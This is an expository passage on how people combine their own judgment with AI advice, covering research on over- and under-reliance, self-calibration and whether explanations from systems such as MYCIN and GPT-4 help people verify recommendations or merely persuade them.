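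How useful an AI system is alone can be very different from how much it adds to a person's judgment. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. An AI system that mostly repeats what the doctor has already noticed adds far less, however accurate it is.

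In this account, a person who ignores every recommendation loses exactly as much through misuse as the information is worth, so the advice has no net effect. Advice does harm only when it changes decisions for the worse, as it did when the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment counted the same evidence twice.

Amin and colleagues model that mistake. The person and the machine each draw on a set of clues, and the *overlap* is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each party is but counts the shared clues twice. If the overlap is below one half, the machine's advice always helps. Above one half, the advice does harm unless the machine is strong enough. For example, suppose the overlap is two thirds and the person's own clues are worth as much as what they knew beforehand. Then advice does harm whenever the machine has less than two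 thirds as much evidence as the person.

A gatekeeper who knows much less than the machine is safe from this harm. If the machine has more than twice as many clues as the person, the person must have fewer than half of the machine's clues, so the overlap is below one half. Such a gatekeeper should gain from the advice, though perhaps less than they would by copying it.

Suppose the machine has four times as much evidence as the person, including everything the person has. If someone with no evidence has an average squared error of 1, and the person's error without advice is 0.67, then the machine's error is 0.33. A person who combines the two judgments but counts the shared evidence twice has an error of 0.37. The advice removes nearly half of the person's error, but the combined answer is slightly less accurate than the machine's alone.

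Amin and colleagues conclude from this model that a sufficiently capable machine will eventually do better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use its advice better. That conclusion depends on the double counting, because a perfect reasoner would never make the machine's answer worse. The model also leaves out the most common failure in the experiments, since its gatekeeper gives the machine's evidence full weight and real gatekeepers usually give it too little. Amin and colleagues name overconfidence and algorithm aversion as possible extensions.

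### Whether less accurate people refuse more

Less accurate people ought to accept more advice, because more of their disagreements with the machine are their own mistakes. To test whether they do, Berger and colleagues took people who had answered both with and without advice and divided them into thirds by unaided accuracy. They found no systematic difference between high and low performers in response bias or discrimination.

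This is evidence against the idea that weak performers are especially stubborn. But the same reluctance harms them more, because it leads them to reject correct advice more often. In the worked example, when both gatekeepers accept advice at the same rate, the one who is 55% accurate refuses correct advice in 25 of every 100 cases, compared with about 6 for the one who is 90% accurate.

The comparison could easily have missed a modest difference, though, because participants in the deepfake dataset judged about ten videos each. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% will often score between 55% and 85% on ten videos, so luck put many people in the wrong third, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

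In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Working alone, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the panel members 71%. Both groups then saw labels from GPT-4 that were right 80% of the time.

| With AI labels and no explanation | Trained tutors | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
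| Wrong although the AI was right (without AI) | 21% (25%) | 13% (22%) |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong (without AI) | 66% (52%) | 76% (54%) |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 74% |

Correct labels helped the tutors less than they helped the panel, and incorrect labels misled the tutors less often. Comparing answers with and without AI suggests that correct labels fixed about 18% of the tutors' mistakes and 40% of the panel's. Incorrect labels turned about 30% of the tutors' correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 47% of the panel's. Neither group shows any sign of telling correct labels from incorrect ones. They differ mainly in response bias, or how readily they accept a label. Because the AI was right four times out of five, the panel's greater readiness to accept its labels was the better policy.

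Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors had more confidence in their own expertise, but the study didn't measure confidence, and the groups differed in other ways, such as average age (22 for the tutors and 39 for the panel). The gap in overall accuracy (70% against 74%) could be due to chance. Unaided, the tutors were about as accurate as the panel, so lower skill can't explain why they refused more advice.

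### Low skill and poor knowledge of one's own skill

A low-skilled person can make good use of a machine without being able to judge any single piece of its advice, as long as they know it is right more often than they are. If the gatekeeper who is 55% accurate knows this, they can accept all the machine's advice and be right 85% of the time.

Suppose this gatekeeper believes that they are right 90% of the time. If that were true, the machine would be wrong in 61% of their disagreements, and it would be sensible for them to keep their own answer. They go wrong because they overestimate their own accuracy, even if they judge the machine's accuracy correctly. Advice is valuable to people with low skill, but they refuse it when they don't know their skill is low.

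People who do badly at a task tend to overrate their performance, which psychologists call the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether such people reject AI advice more often. Its 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw advice that was right on four questions out of six, and could then change their answers. Afterwards they guessed how many of the six they had got right.

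When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, participants who overrated their own score adopted the advice 27% of the time, compared with 58% for those who judged their score accurately. Those who overrated themselves were no better at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong, so their refusals brought no visible benefit. Their final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for those who judged their score accurately.

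Part of that gap comes from how the study sorted people. Participants guessed their final score after receiving advice, so refusing good advice could turn someone into an overrater. For example, two people might each get two questions right alone and guess that they finished with four. If one accepts two corrections and the other refuses them, the first finishes with four and counts as accurate, while the second finishes with two and counts as overrating.

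He and colleagues also gave some participants a short tutorial that showed the correct answers to four questions and explained any mistakes. Afterwards, people who had overrated themselves adopted correct advice more often (36%, up from 24%), and people who had underrated themselves adopted it less often (45%, down from 68%). The underraters' accuracy dropped from 73% to 55%. The researchers suspect that the tutorial made underraters overconfident or put them off the AI. Chance is another likely cause, because someone who scores higher than they guessed on six questions has probably been lucky and is unlikely to be as lucky on the next six. On the second set of questions, people who had taken the tutorial did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who hadn't.

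Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, avoided the sorting problem by measuring people's skill and self-knowledge on cases without AI. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers told this group that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

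The study measures self-knowledge by *calibration*, which here means how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 76% confident on average but right 65% of the time has a gap of 11 points. That was roughly the typical gap, and four in five participants were overconfident.

AI help raised accuracy by about 7 points on average. Caplin and colleagues' estimates imply these gains for people one standard deviation above or below average in skill and in calibration:

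| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 10 points | 7 points |
| High skill | 5 points | 3 points |

Less skilled people gained more from the AI than more skilled people who were equally good at judging their own ability, but people who were worse at judging their ability gained less than others with the same skill. Overconfident people lost most on photographs where the AI was right, and underconfident people lost most where it was wrong, as one would expect if people's confidence in their own ability determines how readily they accept advice.

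The least skilled participants were also among the worst calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain missed part of the benefit. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI help narrowed the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, and that perfect calibration would have raised this to 61%. The second estimate depends on better calibration changing how people use advice, which the experiment didn't test. Poor calibration is only part of the problem. With AI help, 68% of participants still did worse than if they had copied the AI's answers, although only about 20% were not overconfident.

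Professionals show a similar but much weaker pattern. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) applied the same measures to the 227 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment. Their yes-or-no judgements agreed with the expert panel 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more from AI than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained about 0.5 points more than others with similar accuracy. The calibration result lost statistical significance under several reasonable changes to the analysis, including a different measure of calibration. Martin, who also worked on the photograph study, presents both results as associations, not as effects of training people to assess themselves better.

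People's perceived expertise can also change how they respond to the same machine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied a financial adviser system that sometimes withheld its advice. Users with high perceived expertise then accepted more of the advice they did receive, while those with low perceived expertise tended to accept less. The paper's explanation is that repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement tires users with high perceived expertise, and occasionally receiving no advice gives them a rest. Sometimes withholding advice could therefore help confident users but make less confident users, who may need the advice more, less likely to take it.

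Working with AI can make it harder to know one's own skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people using a language model scored better but still overrated their results by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, but that tendency had shrunk or disappeared. People who score well with AI can infer little from that score about how well they would have done alone. To find out whether they are more accurate than the machine, they need to decide some cases without it and later learn the answers.

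## The case for explaining recommendations

People have good reason to hesitate over advice they can't check. A machine's record shows how often it is right in general, but a doctor has to decide about one patient, who may be unlike the patients in the machine's tests. The doctor may also have information the machine lacks, such as the patient's history. Without an explanation, the doctor can't tell whether the machine detected something they missed or failed to account for something they noticed.

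The argument for explanations is that checking an answer can take much less skill than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. But anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 work. If an explanation made a diagnosis similarly easy to check, a gatekeeper could recognise a correct diagnosis they could not have produced, without having to trust the machine.

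The least accurate people would gain the most. An explanation that always showed whether the advice was right would turn anyone into the perfect gatekeeper described earlier, with a joint accuracy of

$$p_{AI} + (1-p_{AI})\,p_H$$

With the machine from the earlier examples, which is right 85% of the time, the results are:

| Gatekeeper alone | Team with the typical acceptance rates | Team with perfect checking |
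|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66.4% | 93.3% |
| 70% | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 98.5% |

Perfect checking adds 27 points for the least accurate gatekeeper and 8 for the most accurate. If all three were persuaded to accept every recommendation, each team would reach only 85%. Real explanations fall well short of making checking perfect, but the table shows why people who favour them hope they will do more than increase trust.

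### From MYCIN to explainable AI

Doctors were asking medical programs for reasons long before neural networks became common. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules its developers have collected from specialists. When MYCIN prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules behind it. A doctor who disagreed could then find the rule to dispute.

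Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*, asked physicians what they would require of a program that gives clinical advice. The physicians ranked the ability to explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions first, well above never making an incorrect diagnosis. That ranking makes sense if they expected to catch the program's mistakes themselves. But it only shows what physicians wanted, and they could have been wrong about what would help them.

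In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system, along with three kinds of explanation: a trace of the rules it had applied, a justification for those rules, and an outline of its overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications had the largest effect. Advocates of explanations would want this effect when the advice is correct, but greater acceptance alone doesn't show that the auditors had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

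MYCIN could easily show its reasons because its rules were already close to sentences. A neural network has no such rules, only a very large set of numerical weights, so researchers in *explainable AI* look for other ways to give people reasons. Some methods, such as LIME and SHAP, approximate the network's behaviour to estimate which features influenced a prediction most. Others mark the regions of an image that appear to have influenced the prediction. A language model can also write an argument for its answer.

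### Marked brain scans

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested marked regions on head CT scans. Participants had to decide whether a patient had an intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

The 125 participants came from ten countries. Fifty were radiologists, and the other 75, whom the researchers called novices, were physicians from other fields and medical trainees. They reviewed 50 patient cases in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Because the same people worked in all three conditions, the results don't depend on differences in skill between groups.

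Refusing correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice did, partly because participants had four times as many opportunities to do it. Any workplace with a fairly accurate AI has the same imbalance, so the result is still relevant to practice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart traces. The professionals gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points on average, and failing to use good advice was both more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

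Doctors in the head-CT trial tended to be very unsure when they rejected correct AI advice, unlike the overconfident fact-checkers described earlier. A doctor in that position may lack a reason to change their mind, and an explanation could supply one.

Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on the harder cases with a haemorrhage. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for the effect on accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who would be right 75% of the time without AI has odds of 3 to 1 of being right. Multiplying those odds by 1.84 gives about 5.5 to 1, or 85%.

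That figure compares correct, annotated advice with no AI, so it combines the benefit of being told the right answer with whatever the annotations added. It also leaves out cases where the AI was wrong, so it would rise even if annotations made people accept all advice.

The fall in under-reliance is better evidence for the annotations themselves, because it must come from a comparison with unannotated advice. Participants without AI had no advice to refuse. The fall shows the direction of the effect but not how many diagnoses the annotations corrected. Yesil's direct comparison is of opinions. Participants rated annotated advice slightly more useful than plain advice (a difference of 0.12 on the rating scale), and the novices especially liked it.

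With correct annotated advice, participants were 1.8 seconds faster per scan than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Yesil suggests that checking the marked features took up the time the advice might have saved. If so, the participants were doing what advocates of explanations want. Still, the researchers conclude that reducing under-reliance will take more than annotations and other current methods of explanation.

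An earlier X-ray experiment also suggests that physicians who don't specialise in reading X-rays benefit considerably from explained advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) varied whether diagnostic advice came with an explanatory mark on the image and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Accuracy was highest when the advice had both a mark and an AI label.

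All the advice in that experiment was correct, so accepting it was always the right choice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the researchers called for work on how to help non-specialists without encouraging them to rely blindly on the software when it errs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that included incorrect recommendations, in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Other experiments have found the opposite. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on the X-ray study, warns in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* that explanations can encourage people to defer to a machine.

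### Written reasoning for radiologists

A mark shows where to look, but a doctor may see the abnormality and still not know which disease caused it. They then need an argument for a particular diagnosis, which a language model can write. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

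The researchers assigned each radiologist at random to work alone or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first was a standard answer with little or no reasoning. The second listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a brief comment. The third worked through the case step by step to a single diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over working without AI |
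|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the standard answer by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3).

One case shows how the formats differed. A 59-year-old woman, blind in one eye for several years, had pain and a mass in that eye and tumours elsewhere in her body. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the eye. The step-by-step answer cited her long-standing blindness as evidence of an old eye disease that had since spread, and gave the diagnosis as metastatic ocular melanoma. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other diseases, none of them melanoma.

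Spitzer and colleagues think that five named possibilities can look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering others. They attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists checking the argument and noticing its faults. To assess this, it helps to see how often the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's (its first answer, in the case of the list):

| Quality of GPT-4's output | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
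|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis correct, explanation incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis incorrect, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation both incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed more of the correct diagnoses and far fewer of the incorrect ones than with the list.

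The comparison with the standard answer gives much less support to the idea that radiologists were checking the argument. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, the two groups followed the diagnosis almost equally often. The groups differed most when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, with readers of step-by-step reasoning following the diagnosis more often. Checking each step should have made them more doubtful. These categories contain few cases, and the formats went wrong on different patients, so the figures can't rule out some checking, but they suggest that part of the benefit came from longer reasoning being more convincing.

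Better advice accounts for another part. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a standard answer, and that difference alone could explain several of the 7.2 points. After the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the standard group 89.6% and the list group 95.8%. Spitzer and colleagues point out that looking only at these cases leaves out the ones where the format of the advice mattered most.

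After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, neither the lead over the standard answer nor the lead over the list was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The standard answer also averaged 63 words and sometimes included a short rationale, so the experiment mostly compares more reasoning with less.

Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that asked them which to buy might not have learned which one improved their diagnoses. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group, so the 12.2-point gain was augmentation, not synergy.

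### When checking is worth the effort

Radiologists can benefit from an explanation only if they read it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to read one by weighing the effort against the benefits, though not necessarily consciously. They can solve the problem themselves, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer without reading the explanation. The last option takes no effort but sometimes gives the wrong result.

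A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let $B$ be the value of a right answer, $p$ the chance that the machine is right, $s$ the effort of solving the problem and $k$ the effort of checking the explanation. Assume that solving always works and that checking always shows whether the advice is right. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the person then solves the problem. The three choices are worth

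$$\text{accept unread} = pB, \qquad \text{solve} = B - s, \qquad \text{check} = B - k - (1-p)s$$

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. A right answer earns 100 cents in every row except the last. We measure effort by the payment a person would want for making it.

| Situation | Accept unread | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (*s* = 10, *k* = 10) | 80 | 90 | 88 | Solve |
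| Hard problem, clear explanation (*s* = 40, *k* = 10) | 80 | 60 | 82 | Check |
| Hard problem, confusing explanation (*s* = 40, *k* = 30) | 80 | 60 | 62 | Accept unread |
| The same problem and explanation, triple reward | 240 | 260 | 262 | Check |

A clear explanation leads people to check the answer to a hard problem when they would otherwise have simply accepted it. It makes no difference on easy problems, because people would solve those themselves anyway.

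Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice about equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when they were easier to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

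This may explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a reading-comprehension question, where reading the machine's explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage. Similarly, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of ingredients whose calories they must also guess. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in nuclear medicine, where explanations made radiologists more willing to accept decision-support software, but deeper explanations made it less usable.

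The maze experiments concern people who accept too much advice. A gatekeeper who has already reached an answer can also avoid effort by keeping it. The same reasoning suggests that making checks easier would also reduce refusals of correct advice, but how much a person expects to gain from checking depends on how likely they think they are to be wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 cents, a check costs 10, and the gatekeeper has a 40% chance of being wrong in a way the check would correct. The check is worth 40 cents. But if they think that chance is only 5%, it seems worth 5 cents and they won't check. The overconfident people who refuse the most correct advice may therefore be the least likely to read the explanation.

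### When an explanation settles the answer

An explanation can also be easy to read without showing whether the advice is right. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let a person verify the machine's answer. For example, a machine asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit might answer yes and draw one. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however often the machine has been wrong before. A person can check this by following the line, whereas finding the route might have meant trying every turning.

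Computer scientists study many problems with this property. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Solutions that people can check this way are called *certificates*, and the paper argues that a useful explanation works like one. An explanation doesn't have to be complete to help, just as a line that covers 90% of the route through a maze still saves most of the work.

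A small change to the question can make the same explanation almost useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the machine must pick the closest one. It draws a path to its choice. The path shows that the exit is reachable, but not that the other two are further away. To check that, a person would need to see the shortest paths to all three exits.

Even in the original maze, drawing a route can only confirm a yes. If the line crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be yes because another route may exist. The machine can't prove that there is no route by drawing a line.

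Marked scans have the same asymmetry. A head CT is a stack of cross-sections, on which fresh blood usually looks brighter than the surrounding brain. When a small bleed is marked, the doctor can check that one place instead of searching the whole stack. But a scan without a haemorrhage has nothing to mark, so the doctor still has to search it all. This could be why annotations helped most on difficult scans that contained a haemorrhage, although the trial wasn't designed to test that explanation.

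Highlighted text is also enough to check some answers but not others. If a machine gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trustworthy encyclopaedia that confirms it, the reader needs only that sentence. But when it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review, as they would have without the machine, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

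*In Search of Verifiability* supports the argument with a table of 29 experimental results. In the five where explanations let people verify the AI's advice, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when the AI gave just a recommendation and a confidence score. However, the researchers compiled the table from published results and judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification. New experiments that classify the explanations in advance would be a stricter test.

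The theory also describes how an explanation can mislead. A wrong answer may come with a plausible reason that does not expose the error, as with the film review. A gatekeeper may also reject a right answer after noticing a flaw in the reason given for it. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's standard output may have done this. They followed 90% of its correct diagnoses when the explanation was correct and 81% when it was not.

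For a single decision, it matters more that an explanation shows whether the answer is right than that it describes how the machine reached it. If the machine guessed the route through the maze and the line crosses no walls, the route still works. Much research on explainable AI instead tries to make explanations *faithful* to the machine's actual reasoning. Faithful explanations help engineers find faults in a model, but a faithful list of numerical weights doesn't help a doctor with one patient if it doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

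Under both theories, explanations should make advice easy to check, but the theories differ on what higher stakes can achieve. A larger reward can persuade someone to follow a complicated route through a maze. It can't help a judge verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because part of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet. Listing the features behind the prediction, such as age and previous arrests, doesn't change that. Medical diagnosis falls between these cases. Pointing out a visible haemorrhage comes close to proving the diagnosis, but a written argument for a rare disease may also fit several others.

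Checking also requires some knowledge of the subject. *In Search of Verifiability* connects this to psychological research finding that groups tend to adopt a member's correct answer when that member can demonstrate it to the others. Demonstrating it depends partly on whether the members who couldn't solve the problem know enough to recognise the solution. An emergency physician who missed a faint abnormality may recognise it once someone marks it, but a trainee may not, and could then only take the mark on trust.

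## The case that explanations persuade more than they inform

Critics of explanations think people usually take them on trust, like a trainee who accepts a diagnosis, right or wrong, because the AI has marked a region of the image. An AI can produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a language model can write a fluent argument for almost anything. If people can't tell good reasons from bad ones, any reason makes them more likely to accept the advice. In signal detection terms, the explanation then changes their response bias but not their discrimination.

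Persuasion alone can still make a team more accurate. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of contested advice by the same amount, $\Delta$, whether the advice is correct or incorrect. The team then gains some cases where the machine is right and the person wrong, and loses some where the reverse is true. The first kind of case outnumbers the second by exactly $p_{AI} - p_H$, however much the two parties' mistakes overlap, because the cases that both get right add equally to each party's accuracy. So

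$$\text{change in joint accuracy} = \Delta\,(p_{AI} - p_H)$$

If acceptance rises by 20 percentage points, the results are:

| Person alone | Machine alone | Change in joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 51.1% | 87% | +7.2 points |
| 70% | 85% | +3.0 points |
| 85% | 85% | None |
| 90% | 85% | −1.0 point |

The figures in the first row come from a real experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people working with the machine scored 74.6%. When the machine is that much better than the person, an explanation that only persuades will look useful. But people would have scored even higher by copying the machine's answers, which they could have done without an explanation.

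### An evenly matched machine

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In every one, the AI alone did better than the person and AI together. In a nutrition task, for example, people scored 46% alone and 74% with AI help, while the AI alone scored 75%. Such results can't show whether people had become better at judging advice or were only copying it more often.

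For their own experiments, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Participants earned more for correct answers, and the review tasks offered a bonus that they couldn't earn by copying the AI. They learned the right answer after each question.

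About 100 people took part in each condition of each task. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. The remaining groups saw the same recommendation and score plus one of three kinds of explanation:

- The first highlighted the words that best supported the AI's answer.
- The second also highlighted the words that best supported the alternative.
- The third, which the researchers called *adaptive*, highlighted words for the alternative only when the AI was unsure.

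In one example of an adaptive explanation, the AI wrongly rated a book review as positive with 62.7% confidence, and participants saw the review's most positive and most negative sentences in different colours. For the LSAT, highlighting words in the question would not have conveyed a logical argument, so participants read short written arguments. The reasoning for each correct answer came from a prep book. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong answer in the same tone and at about the same length, so readers couldn't tell from an argument's style whether the AI was right.

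Teams of people and AI outperformed either alone in all three tasks, but explanations made no significant difference. On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score got 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer got 88%. Explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones on the reviews, so the poor quality of automatic highlights can't be the only reason explanations didn't help.

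Unchanged accuracy alone doesn't show that explanations persuade, because accuracy would also stay the same if nobody read them. Better evidence comes from separating the questions by whether the AI was right. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better than the confidence-score group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, as the formula predicts when the AI and the people are about equally accurate.

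The AI's confidence score was also a strong alternative to explanations. The researchers divided each set of 50 reviews in half by the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews in the more confident half and 18 of the 25 in the less confident half, so seven of its eight mistakes had lower confidence scores. The researchers had corrected the scores beforehand because the AI's raw confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Uncorrected scores may help an organisation's gatekeepers much less.

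Adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but their final accuracy was no higher. Even in the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident, it was right on 18 and wrong on seven. Someone who became equally sceptical of all 25 would reject more correct advice than incorrect advice, so people could gain from doubting the AI only if they knew which of its answers to doubt.

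Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. But people who saw only the score saw the same mistakes and got the same feedback. Either the highlights made the mistakes easier to notice, which would be a benefit, or the difference was due to chance.

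### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no experience of the job. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations with people screening real proposals. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 submissions to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. Seventy-two were experts and 156 were volunteers from the wider community, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*.

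One group of evaluators worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers have published several versions of the results. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest, which concludes that recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Written rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions.

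The harm came mainly from recommendations to reject. Evaluators who read a rationale were especially likely to follow these recommendations, including when an expert panel thought the proposal should advance. The paper argues that rationales reduced "productive overrides", its term for correct refusals of bad advice, because people read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

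This conclusion differs a good deal from those of the earlier versions. The 2024 version was titled *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, and Harvard's summary of it presented written rationales as particularly effective for subjective criteria. The summary also reported that evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal and treated this as a sign of rigour, although rejecting more proposals is rigorous only if the rejected ones are weak. The 2025 version reported that both AI groups made better decisions than people without AI, while the 2026 version reports an improvement only for the group given bare recommendations. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, adding a rationale to a recommendation increased compliance without improving quality.

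It is less clear how much the rationales increased compliance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology consultancy's account of the 2026 version, reports that evaluators' decisions matched the AI's about 75% of the time in both AI groups, and 54% of the time in the group that never saw its advice. If evaluators with rationales followed more of the AI's rejections but matched it equally often overall, they must have followed fewer of its recommendations to pass a proposal. In that case, the rationales mainly made evaluators harsher rather than more obedient. But the figures are rounded, so a small increase in overall compliance might not show.

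The judgement of four experts set the standard for a correct decision, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. The evidence also covers only 48 proposals, though each received about 60 decisions. GPT-4 can have wrongly rejected only some of the proposals, so a few unusually convincing rationales could account for much of the harm.

### More persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should lead people to accept more advice and make more mistakes. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their predictions before analysing the results.

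Participants read a table of facts about a person. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, from details such as study time and past failures. The others predicted whether an adult's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only that prediction. The other three groups also read explanations, which were neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The explanations were of similar length and difficulty. To discourage skimming, their words appeared gradually. After each of the 20 cases, participants learned the right answer.

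| Explanation | Predicted effect on accuracy | What happened to accuracy | What happened to reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | No significant change | Rose significantly |
| Somewhat persuasive | Fall | No significant change | Rose, but possibly by chance |
| Extremely persuasive | Larger fall | No significant change | No clear rise |

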